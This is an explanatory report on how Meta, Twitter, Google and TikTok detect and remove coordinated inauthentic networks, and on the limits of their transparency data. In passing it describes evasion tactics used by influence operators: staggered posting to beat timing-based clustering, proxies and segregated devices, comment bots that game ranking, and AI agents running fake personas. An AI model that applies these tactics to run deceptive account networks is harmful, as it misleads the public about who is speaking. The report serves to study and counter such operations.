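# How well social media platforms have policed coordinated inauthentic networks

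## Coordinated inauthentic networks and how platforms look for them

A coordinated inauthentic network is a group of social media accounts whose operators use false identities together to mislead people about who is speaking. Governments, political parties and commercial firms have all run such networks, usually to make a cause look more popular than it is or to pass off a foreign message as a local one. Facebook, whose parent company took the name Meta in 2021, coined the usual term for this, coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB). Since 2017, Facebook and the other large platforms have removed such networks and published their own transparency reports on what they removed. The companies, outside researchers, former employees and people who doubt that the networks matter much disagree about how good that record is. Much of the disagreement arises because platforms can see information that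 nobody else can.

The public history begins with the 2016 US presidential election, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", ran accounts that posed as Americans. On 27 April 2017 three members of Facebook's security staff described "false amplifiers", fake accounts that work together to manipulate political discussion, in *Information Operations and Facebook* (Weedon, Nuland and Stamos, 2017). They declined to name a sponsor. In a September post, Stamos (2017), then the company's chief security officer, disclosed that about 470 fake accounts and Pages, probably run from Russia, had bought roughly 3,000 ads for about $100,000 between June 2015 and May 2017. Most of the ads were about subjects such as race, immigration and gun rights and did not mention the election or a candidate. Stamos did not name the operator, but PBS identified it as the Internet Research Agency. A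 separate search for ads with even a weak Russian connection found about 2,200 more, bought for around $50,000 by buyers who had not necessarily broken any rule. Meta's list of disclosures starts with the September post. In July 2018 *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (Meta, 2018) announced the removal of 32 Pages and accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", the company's new term, and admitted that the company did not yet know who ran them. Attribution, the judgment of who is behind a network, is a separate step from finding that the network is fake.

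### Who runs the networks

Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy limits the term CIB to particularly sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators work to evade detection or appear authentic. Earlier versions also required that the network "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Meta has since dropped that test, so on paper the rule now extends beyond politics, although the cases it publishes as CIB are still mostly political. The policy doesn't define how sophisticated the deception must be, which leaves Meta's investigators considerable discretion. TikTok uses the term "covert influence operations" for much the same thing.

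A state-backed network belongs to a government, army or ruling party, or to someone working on its behalf. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) attributed one such network to ANO Dialog, an organization that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. Its operators used 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages and 13 Instagram accounts to promote the "Strong Armenia" party before Armenia's parliamentary election of June 2026. One persona, "Ani", was presented as a 25-year-old living between Berlin and Yerevan, and her pictures were probably AI-generated.

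Influence-for-hire firms do similar work for paying clients. The same Meta report covers an operation in Israel with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, whose operators posed as local news outlets, religious organizations and activists in eight countries. They pushed partisan content in Togo and Gabon, anti-government messages in Iran and Angola, and anti-immigrant campaigns in France, Britain and Australia. Meta judged that the operators were probably serving several distinct clients, which seems the most likely explanation for such a wide range of causes.

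Engagement sellers deliver likes, followers, views and comments from fake or compromised accounts, and have no stake in the buyer's message. Their customers may be restaurants or members of parliament. Meta's 2026 report contains no clear example of such a seller. The closest case is a stock of more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, nearly all dormant, mass-produced in Pakistan. Meta believes the makers were aging the accounts for later use in scams, possibly by other people, and removed them under its fraud policy. Account farms also appear to have supplied some of the profiles in a pro-Russian network based in France and Spain, which Meta removed in 2026.

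Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a network is motivated by money or politics. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher, then Meta's head of security policy, warned that spammers who use US political issues to draw people to pages full of ads can look like an influence operation at first glance.

### Why the rule concerns behavior

Rules against coordinated inauthentic networks target deceptive behavior rather than content. One person who runs ten thousand fake accounts praising cats breaks these rules, even if every post is harmless and many are true, because readers believe that ten thousand strangers are speaking. A woman who posts a false claim about a vaccine under her own name does not break them, though she may break a separate rule on misinformation. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019), Facebook said it acts based on behavior, "not based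 on who the actors behind it are or what they say".

Platforms have practical reasons to police behavior rather than content. Operators often post material that no content rule would catch. A second network that Meta attributed to ANO Dialog, for example, promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, to Americans. A behavior rule also spares the company from deciding which side of a political argument is right, and it applies equally to foreign and domestic operators. Wording has also become very easy to vary. Meta found generative AI in every network it described in its August 2026 report, but it says behavioral and technical signals still exposed the operators. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the report would not include a network that those signals had missed.

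The principle has exceptions. The same policy forbids governments that block social media from using their official accounts to deny certain attacks on other states, which is a rule about who is speaking and what they say. A harder problem is that real people who care about the same thing also post the same links at the same time, so their behavior can resemble that of an inauthentic network.

### Detection step by step

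Platforms can first catch a fake account at registration. *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* (Schultz, 2019), by the company's vice president of analytics, describes systems that look for accounts created in bulk from one location and sometimes block whole ranges of IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Other systems check new sign-ups for suspicious email addresses and for behavior the company has seen in fakes it removed earlier. In the Pakistani case, a script created the accounts in bursts and gave them Hindi names that no Hindi speaker would choose, some unpronounceable strings of repeated consonants.

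After registration, the platform records the device, IP address and time of each login, and the card used to pay for any ads. It has reason to investigate if an account's owner claims to live in Ohio but logs in only during Moscow office hours, or if twenty supposedly unrelated Pages pay with the same card. Meta described a gift-card fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages in which the accounts appeared to belong to people in many countries. A small number of devices connected to a disproportionately large share of the accounts, and Meta traced the core of the network to Nigeria.

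Outsiders get none of this and have only names, posts, follower counts and posting times. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) tested how well such data identifies trolls, using 12,064 Reddit users, 99 of whom Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. The Russian accounts were about twice as likely as ordinary users to post again within a minute (25.2 percent against 12.8) and over three times as likely to fall silent for more than 72 hours. The researchers trained one classifier on patterns of action, such as starting a thread or replying, and another on the text of the posts. They scored both on macro-F1, which penalizes missed trolls as well as wrongly accused users and gives the small group as much weight as the large one. The action patterns reached 94.9 percent and the text 91.2. With only the first three actions of each account, the gap widened to 91.4 against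 74.2.

These are strong results for public data, but all 99 accounts came from one operation that Reddit had already caught. A low error rate can also produce many false flags on a large platform. If trolls ran 10,000 of a platform's 100 million accounts, a classifier that caught 95 percent of the troll accounts and wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of the others would flag 9,500 trolls and about 500,000 genuine users, so the platform could not safely remove accounts on that basis alone.

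Investigators look for links between accounts. They start from one suspicious account, list the others that share its device, phone number, payment card or Page administrators, and then repeat the search from each of those. Any single link may be innocent, since families share laptops and students share a dormitory's internet connection, but several independent links among the same accounts are much harder to explain away.

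### Connecting accounts that act together

Graph methods apply the same idea to what accounts post. The analyst draws each account as a point and joins two points with a line if both accounts shared the same item, such as a link, a video or a string of hashtags, within a short time. The more items the two accounts have in common, the greater the line's weight. The analyst then deletes every line whose weight is below a chosen threshold and examines the clusters that remain.

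An invented example shows how much depends on the threshold. Five accounts, A to E, each post ten links in a week. One operator runs A, B and C from a script. D and E belong to real people in a campaign to save a local hospital, and both post the campaign's links as soon as its newsletter arrives. The operator pushes some of the campaign's links too. The similarity of two accounts is the number of links that both posted within 60 seconds of each other, divided by ten.

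| Pair | Links in common within 60 seconds | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 0.9 |
| A and C | 8 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 8 | 0.8 |
| D and E | 5 | 0.5 |
| D with A, B or C | 3 | 0.3 |
| E with A, B or C | 2 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the analyst keeps three lines and gets one cluster containing exactly the three fakes. Raising the threshold to 0.85 leaves only A and B, so the analyst misses C. Lowering it to 0.4 adds a second cluster of D and E, who are real activists. At 0.3, D connects to all three fakes and E connects to D, so all five accounts form a single cluster. A platform that removed the whole cluster would silence the two activists along with the operator.

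The operator can also evade detection by spacing out the posts. If the script makes B post three minutes after A, and C three minutes after B, the similarity among the fake accounts drops to zero while D and E stay at 0.5, so the method now finds only the activists. A ten-minute window would catch the fake accounts again, but it would also catch more real people who happened to share the same news. The platform in this example can tell the two groups apart by checking whether the accounts in a cluster share a device, which an outside researcher usually cannot do.

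In *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) collected 24,463 TikTok videos that carried German party hashtags in the two weeks before the European election of June 2024. They linked accounts that reused the same descriptions, hashtag sequences, music, speech or images, and they tried time limits of one, two and five minutes as well as minimum numbers of shared items. The number of shared items was more informative than the timing, since many similar posts went up over longer periods. Some clusters looked suspicious because their accounts were active only around the election and had usernames made of the word "user" or a woman's first name plus a string of digits. Others contained the official campaign accounts of Volt, a small pro-European party. Linking accounts by music produced a large cluster around "L'amour Toujours", a song that had become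 popular on the German far right. Its accounts stayed active after the election and showed no clear signs of automation, and the researchers thought they were more likely to be real supporters using a shared sound. With public data, the researchers could not say that any cluster was more than potentially coordinated.

### Two pipelines

One way platforms use these signals is to remove fake accounts automatically, and Schultz says most are removed within minutes of their creation. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it acted on about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025, and that its systems found 99.9 percent of them before any user reported them.

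In the other pipeline, specialists run a small number of investigations, each ending in a takedown, the removal of a whole network at once. Meta calls this "Network Disruption" and prefers it to piecemeal removal because it makes the operators' return harder. In the same evidence to the committee, Meta counted six coordinated networks in its latest threat report, which together had about 1,450 Facebook accounts, 199 Pages and 704 Instagram accounts. The periods do not match exactly, but the automated systems removed roughly 760,000 Facebook accounts for every one removed as part of a named network.

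Success in the first pipeline is weak evidence of success in the second because the two face different opponents. Schultz acknowledged that crude attacks can "totally dominate" the automated count. For example, a spammer who tries to create a million accounts from one IP address adds a million to the total, although no user ever sees them. The pro-Russian network in France and Spain had eight Facebook accounts and 24 Pages, and about 184,200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. The 99.9 percent figure would have been the same if Meta had never found this network, because it is a share of the accounts Meta acted on and excludes accounts that neither Meta nor its users noticed.

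Conversely, a company with excellent investigators may still be poor at clearing out bulk fakes. Dormant accounts like the Pakistani stock are difficult for automated systems because, as Meta concedes, they generate almost none of the activity that its usual classifiers rely on. The pipelines do help each other. After Meta's investigators identified Doppelganger, a persistent Russian campaign it first reported in 2022, its engineers built automated defenses specific to that campaign. But that kind of help depends on someone finding the network first.

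### The missing total

To judge either pipeline, one would want to know the detection rate, the share of all fake activity on a platform that the platform finds. The companies publish how much they find, but nobody knows the total.

For ordinary fake accounts, there is a partial substitute. In its European report under the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, Meta estimated that fake accounts made up about 4 percent of Facebook's daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 percent in the fourth. Its removals rose from 692 million to 1.1 billion over the same two quarters. Because the estimated share of fakes rose along with removals, a large removal count is not good evidence of a clean platform. The estimate can include harmless profiles that people set up for their pets, and it counts only the fakes that Meta can recognize. Meta also leaves blocked sign-ups out of its published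 counts, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, and Schultz explained that the company cannot know how many attempts it blocks when it shuts out whole IP ranges.

Meta publishes no comparable estimate for coordinated networks. It reports having disrupted hundreds of them since 2017, but that count doesn't show what share of the networks it found. A platform that removed 100 of 120 networks would report the same figure as one that removed 100 of 1,000.

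The gap distorts measures of reach as well. In April 2017 Weedon and colleagues calculated that posts from the operations Facebook had identified accounted for under 0.1 percent of the reach of all civic posts between September and December 2016. Facebook could measure the reach of all civic content, but the operations' share was uncertain because it covered only accounts the company already suspected. The paper did not mention political ads, and Stamos disclosed the 3,000 ads five months later. Estimating the detection rate requires evidence from outside the removal counts, for instance from buying fake engagement and seeing how much of it survives.

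## The companies' case for their own removal record

Because the companies can't show what share of coordinated networks they find, they defend their record by arguing that they hold evidence nobody else has, that they apply the same rule regardless of who is speaking, and that they usually remove a network before it has built an audience. Meta has made this case at the greatest length and has the longest series of reports to support it.

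Lindsay Hundley, Meta's threat intelligence lead, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the company's investigators uncover the most sophisticated operations, Meta discloses them so that others can defend themselves, and engineers build what the investigators learned into automated detection (transcript on openparliament.ca). On this view, removing 30 accounts may achieve little, but disclosure lets staff at TikTok, a newspaper or a foreign ministry see which web domains and fake institutes belong to the same operators. Meta also posts technical indicators from its cases on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data.

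In its August 2026 report, Meta counted hundreds of networks it had disrupted since its public reporting began. They originated in 81 countries and targeted at least 135. Russia was the most frequent source, with 53 networks, followed by Iran with 41 and China with 14. These three countries account for at most about half of the total. The rest of the networks came from many other countries, and some were aimed at domestic audiences. The United States was the most frequent target, followed by Ukraine and France.

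### Evidence that only the platform holds

The claim about private evidence is most believable where the operators knew what Meta looks at and tried to hide it. One Iranian network posed as researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates in Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries. Its operators used proxy servers, which disguise where a user is connecting from, and devices with no history linking one account to another. A second network, which posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities, connected only through US and Canadian IP addresses, so its login locations matched its cover story. A third targeted Azerbaijan, and its operators gave each fake news brand its own staff and devices. Meta still linked all three to Iran, which would have been very hard for an outsider who could see only the public posts.

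Meta doesn't disclose which links exposed these networks, because that would teach future operators what to avoid. The secrecy is sensible, but it means readers have to take the attribution largely on trust.

Some cases also begin with evidence from outside the platforms. Meta found one Russian network only after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shared information about it. The network's operators had invented an "International Burke Institute", supposedly an academic body in Israel, with a "Burke Sovereignty Index" that purported to measure how independent each country was. They gave the institute AI-generated analysts and posted papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. Meta also credits the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC with first drawing attention to a separate case, a sham polling institute aimed at Moldova.

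There is decent evidence that Meta applies the rule across political lines, at least among the networks it publishes. The August report includes a network in Ukraine and Bulgaria that promoted support for Ukraine's military, alongside several that attacked Ukraine. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, which Meta published in March 2026, describes a domestic Pakistani network that promoted the country's central government. But the reports don't show whether investigators look equally hard everywhere, because they don't cover investigations that Meta didn't open or finish.

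### How large an audience the networks had

The third argument, that removal usually comes early, is the easiest to test. Meta said that in the fourth quarter of 2025 it disrupted an Iranian operation aimed at English speakers, a few months after the operation began and before it could build an authentic audience. In its European report, Meta said the same about an operation involving Poland and Belarus.

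The August 2026 report gives figures for twelve networks. The table below adds up the followers of each network's Pages, groups and Instagram accounts, so someone who followed both a Page and an Instagram account counts twice. A dash means Meta gave no spending figure.

| Origin and audience | Facebook accounts | Pages | Instagram accounts | Followers | Ad spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel; eight countries | 215 | 4 | 1,044 | 280,500 | $100 |
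| France and Spain; France and seven African countries | 8 | 24 | 6 | 189,600 | $21,400 |
| Iran; mainly Azerbaijan | 15 | 7 | 96 | 100,800 | – |
| Iran; United States | 4 | 0 | 31 | 79,400 | – |
| Russia; Ukraine, Moldova, Middle East and Africa | 16 | 24 | 0 | 64,600 | $27,600 |
| Russia (ANO Dialog); Armenia and its diaspora | 25 | 13 | 13 | 20,000 | – |
| Iran; Nigeria, South Africa and others | 23 | 13 | 11 | 17,400 | – |
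| Russia; Hungary | 6 | 4 | 0 | 15,200 | $1,400 |
| Russia (ANO Dialog); Moldova, US, Ukraine and Africa | 69 | 58 | 14 | 8,900 | – |
| Russia (Social Design Agency); EU and Ukraine | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1,300 | – |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; ten countries | 72 | 0 | 16 | 500 | – |
| Russia ("Burke Institute"); mainly France | 7 | 9 | 8 | 400 | $6,400 |

Seven of the twelve networks had 20,000 followers or fewer, which broadly supports the companies' case. The other five each had more than 60,000 and together had about 92 percent of the followers in the table. So Meta may well catch most networks early but miss the ones with the most reach until they have grown.

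Judging by the table, the number of accounts also seems a poor guide to a network's importance. The network in Ukraine and Bulgaria had nine times as many Facebook accounts as the one in France and Spain, but well under one percent as many followers.

The operators in France and Spain built their following partly by working around Meta's rules on political advertising. They attracted followers with patriotic but non-political ads, then posted political material to them without paying to promote it. The Pages had local branding, and those in France carried anti-Ukrainian messages while those in the Sahel praised military cooperation with Moscow. Meta concluded that foreign freelancers ran the operation, probably for Russian individuals who wanted to hide its origin. The network used the same ad designs as other known Russian operations while they were running, which suggests a common supplier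 or client.

The Israel-based network spent almost nothing on ads. Its operators built a small number of main accounts and surrounded them with automated fake accounts that wrote relevant comments, so that Instagram's ranking systems would show the main accounts to more people. They called this arrangement "Mother-Child". Ahead of France's municipal elections in March 2026, the main accounts attacked candidates and spread claims about the "Islamization" of France. A small cluster of the fake accounts also commented on the New York mayoral campaign.

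It's unclear how many of the network's 248,000 Instagram followers were real people. Meta counts each following account once, so the operators' own 1,044 Instagram accounts could account for less than half a percent of them. The rest might be genuine readers or followers bought from an engagement seller. Meta does not publish a breakdown.

Bought followers are a real possibility because Meta has found them before. In August 2023 it announced the removal of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation. Tech.co's *Meta Deletes Thousands of Facebook and Insta ‘Spamouflage’ Accounts* reported over 7,000 Facebook accounts, almost 1,000 Pages, more than half a million followers and about $3,500 in ad spending. According to Calma, in *Facebook cracks down on global disinformation campaign linked to law enforcement*, Meta thought the followers had probably come from engagement farms. Anyone who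 took that follower count at face value would have badly overrated the operation. Inflated counts make a late takedown look worse than it was and a trivial network look like an important catch.

Some networks did grow very large before Facebook acted. In December 2019 the company removed one with operators in Vietnam and the United States, built around a media outlet called The BL. About 55 million accounts followed at least one of its Pages, and it had spent almost $9.5 million on ads. The *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an outside tally of 214 operations in 71 of Meta's reports up to the end of 2025, counts more than $22.7 million in disclosed ad spending across 156 operations. The BL's spending would be about two fifths of that. Nothing in the 2026 reports is on a comparable scale, which might mean that Meta now stops such networks sooner, or that the remaining operators spend less on ads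 and keep their Pages smaller.

### AI in the removed networks

Meta found that every network in its August report used generative AI, though the uses varied widely. At the simple end, operators generated profile photos, which Facebook had already noticed among The BL's accounts in 2019. At the other end, operators of the Israel-based network connected an AI company's model to their software so that fake accounts could write comments automatically. In the Armenian campaign, ANO Dialog's operators made videos in which an invented person looked the same as in her profile photo. Keeping her appearance consistent would previously have taken a lot of manual work.

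A year earlier, Meta had treated inauthentic networks' use of AI as occasional and mostly limited to well-funded operators. It now calls AI a near-standard component, but still concludes that detection by behavior works, because AI changes what accounts post more than how they connect to each other. This reasoning is sound up to a point, because although a language model can give 1,000 accounts 1,000 different writing styles, somebody still has to register, host and log in to them.

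AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks without constant prompting, could weaken that argument by also registering accounts and logging in. In its August report, Meta wrote that threat actors had not yet used agents extensively at scale and that the defenders' advantage was "real, but likely not indefinite". About three weeks later, The Jerusalem Post (2026) summarized a New York Times investigation that found Chinese and Iranian state-backed groups and two private Israeli firms using agents to run thousands of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents ran on Chinese open-source models, and US officials said the agents handled every stage of a campaign, including opening the accounts. The investigation somewhat weakens Meta's statement, although the August report mainly covered the first half of the year.

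One of the firms, IntelEye of Tel Aviv, had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said that only about 1,000 were operational and that their comments did little to boost engagement. He denied that the company runs influence campaigns and described the work as defensive research. Sellek's account doesn't establish why the rest of the accounts were unusable. If platforms had blocked them, that would be good evidence for the platforms' defenses.

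AI companies can detect some of this activity because they see what operators ask a model to do. In April 2025 Anthropic described an influence-for-hire operation that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. The operators had it write the text and decide when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see the full audience of a post on another company's platform, so their reports are more useful as leads than as measures of harm. A group that runs an open-source model on its own computers, as IntelEye did, avoids this scrutiny.

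### What other platforms publish

Twitter gave outsiders more to check than Meta does. In October 2018 it opened a public archive with the tweets and media of 3,841 accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency and 770 that probably originated in Iran. Anyone could download the data, though Twitter masked the names of smaller accounts. It kept adding networks until December 2021, when it disclosed 3,465 more accounts. Its successor, X, has not continued the series. Meta shares data on removed networks through an archive in its Content Library, but only with researchers it considers qualified.

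Companies can report very different removal counts for the same campaign, as they did for a Chinese operation against the Hong Kong protests. In August 2019 Twitter disclosed 936 core accounts and said it had suspended about 200,000 more before they became substantially active, many of them created after its first suspensions. A month later it released data on about 4,300 of the larger group. Acting on a tip from Twitter, Facebook removed five accounts, seven Pages and three groups. Google closed 210 YouTube channels. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies because they depend partly on where the operators chose to work and on whether a company counts the disposable accounts that an operator keeps creating after each suspension. Twitter could have reported a total of 936 or about 201,000, depending on whether it included the larger group.

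Google's own reports list campaigns with hardly any description. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* records the closure of 13 YouTube channels linked to Argentina that supported a candidate in Colombia's presidential election, and 110 linked to Chile that supported one candidate and criticized another. It does not name the candidates. The entries give the number of channels, the language and the political slant, and often a country, but not subscribers or views. Platforms say they judge behavior, yet these descriptions are nearly all about content. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Google Shuts Down 449 Korean Political YouTube Channels over 'Opinion Manipulation'* (2026), Google closed 367 Korean channels in May 2026 alone, ahead of local elections. Some supported the government and politicians, and some criticized them. Korean voters cannot tell from the bulletin whether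 the channels were fake or merely opinionated.

The number of channels Google removes also varies sharply by quarter. It closed 18,532 in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* (2025). For the previous quarter, PPC Land's *Google dismantles 9,800 channels in Q2 2025 coordinated influence operations* (2025) and Storyboard18's *Google removes nearly 11,000 YouTube channels tied to Chinese and Russian propaganda* give different totals, though both cover the same bulletin.

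TikTok's reports on covert influence operations are closer to Meta's, with account and follower numbers for each network. In May 2024 TikTok said it had disrupted 15 operations in the first four months of that year and removed 3,001 associated accounts, an average of about 200 per operation. Like Meta, TikTok decides where one network ends and the next begins, so its count of disrupted operations depends on its own judgment.

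### What the counts can support

That discretion makes a rising total harder to interpret. Social Media Today quoted Meta's running totals in late 2024 as 39 networks from Russia, 31 from Iran and 11 from China. By August 2026, the Russian total had grown by 14 and the Iranian total by 10. Meanwhile, the operators behind Doppelganger had split their work into smaller campaigns. A company that counts each offshoot separately will report more disruptions without removing more activity.

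Meta reported removing one network that targeted a European country in each half of 2025. At least seven of the twelve networks in its August 2026 report targeted audiences in the European Economic Area. Russia may have stepped up its efforts, especially before Hungary's election, or Meta may have investigated more, and the count of finished cases would rise either way. Between the March and August 2026 reports, the number of networks doubled from six to twelve, while the number of Facebook accounts in them fell from about 1,450 to 470.

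The companies also choose what they count. As Gleicher explained in 2020, Meta routinely acts against deceptive networks that fall short of its definition of CIB, but publishes only "notable examples" of them. Meta can also leave out who was responsible. In the August report, it named ANO Dialog and the Social Design Agency, but it attributed the Israel-based network only to "individuals based in Israel" and did not name the network's likely clients.

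*BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (Fittarelli, Scott-Railton and Scott, 2026), from The Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes an Israeli firm, BlackCore, that did similar work. Journalists had linked BlackCore to a campaign around the same French municipal elections. This may be the operation Meta reported, since the country, the target and the date all match. But The Citizen Lab found that BlackCore had trained government employees in Angola and supervised them as they launched an influence operation, whereas Meta reported anti-government messages there. A for-hire firm could serve both sides, or two firms could be involved. Meta has the account records that might show which is true. Le Monde had written about the French campaign in early March, more than five months before Meta's report appeared.

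Part of that delay comes from Meta's schedule. Meta first published individual posts, each usually about one or a few networks, then moved to monthly reports in 2020 and quarterly ones in 2022. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025*, published that August, Meta said it was changing the threat report's format and would skip that quarter. The next report, in December, covered two quarters, and since March 2026 the reports have come out twice a year. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed the new schedule to its regulatory reporting duties, including those under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Researchers may now wait half a year for details of a removed network, by which time its operators have probably moved on.

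The new labels also make comparisons over time harder. The "H2 2026" report mainly covers the first half of 2026, and the "H1 2026" report came out on 11 March, less than three months into that half. Meta told the UK parliamentary committee that it had disrupted the March report's six networks in the first half of 2026, but according to its own summary, it disrupted at least one of them in the fourth quarter of 2025.

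### Meta's estimate of fake accounts

Meta's estimate of the share of fake accounts among its users comes closest to measuring what remains on the platform after removals. Reviewers examine a limited sample of accounts and judge which ones exist to break the rules, including bots and spam. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing to the US securities regulator, gives the latest estimate. In the fourth quarter of 2025, less than 5 percent of the people Meta counted as using any of its main apps each day had only such accounts. Meta publishes this figure once a year, in its annual report, so the next one is due in early 2027.

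The estimated share of Facebook's monthly active accounts that are fake has changed little over the years. Youn (2019), in *Facebook takes down more than 3 billion fake accounts in 6 months*, put it at 5 percent, when the company was disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts a quarter. The estimate was 3 percent and then 4 percent in the first half of 2025, and Meta removed 687 million fake accounts in the second quarter. The share changed little even though removals differed by a factor of three. This fits Schultz's point that crude attacks account for most removals, and it suggests that the stock of surviving fakes is fairly stable.

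PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* reports a less charitable interpretation from a video advertising trade group, whose members compete with Meta for advertisers' money. The group argued that Meta should have banned far more accounts, because it tolerates so many violations before it acts. This may be true of advertisers, who get this tolerance, but it's weak evidence about fake accounts, because Meta removes most of them without a series of warnings.

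The figures aren't strictly comparable. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta switched from a share of monthly users to a share of daily users in its European reports. In the fourth quarter, it also added new data signals to its method and gave more weight to recent activity, and it attributes the increase in its company-wide estimate to those changes. The rise from 4 to 5 percent on Facebook that quarter may therefore be due more to better measurement than to an increase in fake accounts, which would mean the earlier estimates were too low.

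The estimate is almost useless for coordinated networks because it leaves out anyone Meta identifies as having at least one genuine account, even if that person also runs fake ones. Meta tries to work out which accounts belong to the same person from device information, IP addresses and usernames. Suppose an operator has a real Facebook profile and also runs 30 fake activists. If Meta matches all the accounts correctly, the operator counts as one legitimate user and the 30 activists add nothing to the share. The 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the Israel-based network would be far too few to change a percentage of billions of people, even if Meta failed to match any of them.

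## The outside researchers' case for independent checking

Outside researchers spent several years trying to check the platforms' record so that the public would have to take less of it on trust. The most active worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group at Stanford University; the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington; and Graphika, a company that maps online communities. These researchers point out that a platform has private records of its own accounts but only a limited view of what the same operators do elsewhere. Outsiders lack those records, but they can follow a persona or a web address from Facebook to Telegram to a sham news site.

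DiResta (2026), who spent years analyzing takedowns at the Observatory, makes this case in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*. DiResta argues that technical signals might convince Twitter that a network was operating from China without showing who ran it, whether the Chinese government directed it or whether it achieved anything. The Observatory's evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes didn't. On this view, a takedown deserves full confidence only when both the platform and outsiders have examined it.

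### How the arrangement worked

The platforms investigated, decided what to remove, and kept the technical evidence to themselves. Facebook often gave a partner organization a list of accounts and Pages shortly before taking them down. The partner saved what it could while the posts were still public, looked for related material on other services, and published its own report. In other cases the partner received files of posts after the takedown.

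The Stanford Internet Observatory, which has since closed, published more than 70 such analyses between 2019 and 2024. They covered networks linked to Russia, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Venezuela, Pakistan and other countries, and the operators included armies, political parties and public relations firms. In a June 2022 case, Meta shared part of a network of 42 Pages, nine groups, 259 profiles and 107 Instagram accounts, and the Observatory sorted the activity into three clusters by topic. Meta had linked the entire network to a single Israeli public relations firm, Mind Force. Without that evidence, someone working from the posts alone could easily have reported three separate operations.

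Gleicher (2021) reports in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that by December 2021 Meta had shared information on more than 150 removed networks with independent researchers. Data on about 100 of them was in a pilot archive that Meta had opened in late 2020 to a small group, including teams from DFRLab, the Observatory, Graphika, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and Cardiff University. The archive let them view posts much as they had originally appeared, instead of in the large spreadsheets they had often worked from before.

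By early 2022 Twitter's public archive held 37 datasets from 17 countries and more than 200 million posts, according to X. Twitter then ended public releases and set up the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium. Members also received the names of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, which the public files masked in case some belonged to genuine users or hijacking victims. This helped cross-platform research considerably, because a researcher who knows a fake persona's username can search for it on other platforms. But ordinary readers could no longer download new datasets and check the findings themselves.

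Applicants to Twitter's consortium needed a position at a university, newsroom, nonprofit or research group, experience with large datasets, a specific research purpose in the public interest and a secure way to store the data. Twitter excluded people who worked mainly for governments or companies, and anyone who planned to pass the data to a government. Members signed a data agreement, but Twitter did not review their work. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that members' reports were "independent from Twitter".

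During a pilot, Twitter shared data on about 15 operations with partners that included the Observatory and Cazadores de Fake News, a Venezuelan group, according to Silicon Republic's *Twitter opens content moderation consortium to researchers globally*. Twitter then invited researchers around the world to apply to join the consortium. Bastos (2025), in *Visual Identities in Troll Farms*, counted 115,474 accounts in the consortium's database, all removed between 2017 and 2022.

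### Three takedowns in the spring of 2019

On 1 April 2019 Facebook removed 103 Pages, groups and accounts whose operators posed as military fans, Kashmiri community groups, hobbyists and news outlets. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Spam From India and Pakistan*, Gleicher linked the network to employees of Inter-Services Public Relations (ISPR), the Pakistani military's media wing. Facebook had found it through its own investigations in the region before India's election. About 2.8 million accounts followed at least one of the Pages, although the operators spent only about $1,100 on ads.

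Facebook gave DFRLab the names shortly before the removal, and DFRLab's *Pakistan Army's Covert Social Network* supplied much of the network's history. Some accounts dated from 2010 and 2011. The largest Page, "Pakistan Cyber Defence News", began in 2014, called itself first the "unofficial" and then the "official" Pakistan Defence page, and had over 1.6 million followers by the end. DFRLab counted over 3 million followers across the network, but this total included people more than once if they followed more than one Page.

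DFRLab could not fully confirm that ISPR staff ran the Pages. Several Pages praised ISPR's director general by name, and one advertised an event that ISPR organized in March 2018. These posts fit Facebook's attribution, but sincere admirers of the army might have posted the same things. DFRLab also had less evidence than Facebook did, because four of the groups disappeared before it could open them and two more were closed to outsiders.

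The Iranian takedown came a few days earlier, on 26 March 2019, when Facebook removed over 500 Pages, groups and accounts. DFRLab's *KEY FINDINGS* reported that Pages claiming to be local sent readers to websites that copied articles word for word from Iranian state outlets such as PressTV, without crediting them. DFRLab found Pages in about a dozen languages, covering at least 15 countries, and most of these Pages were run largely by people in Iran. Outsiders could check where a Page was run from because Facebook displayed its managers' countries.

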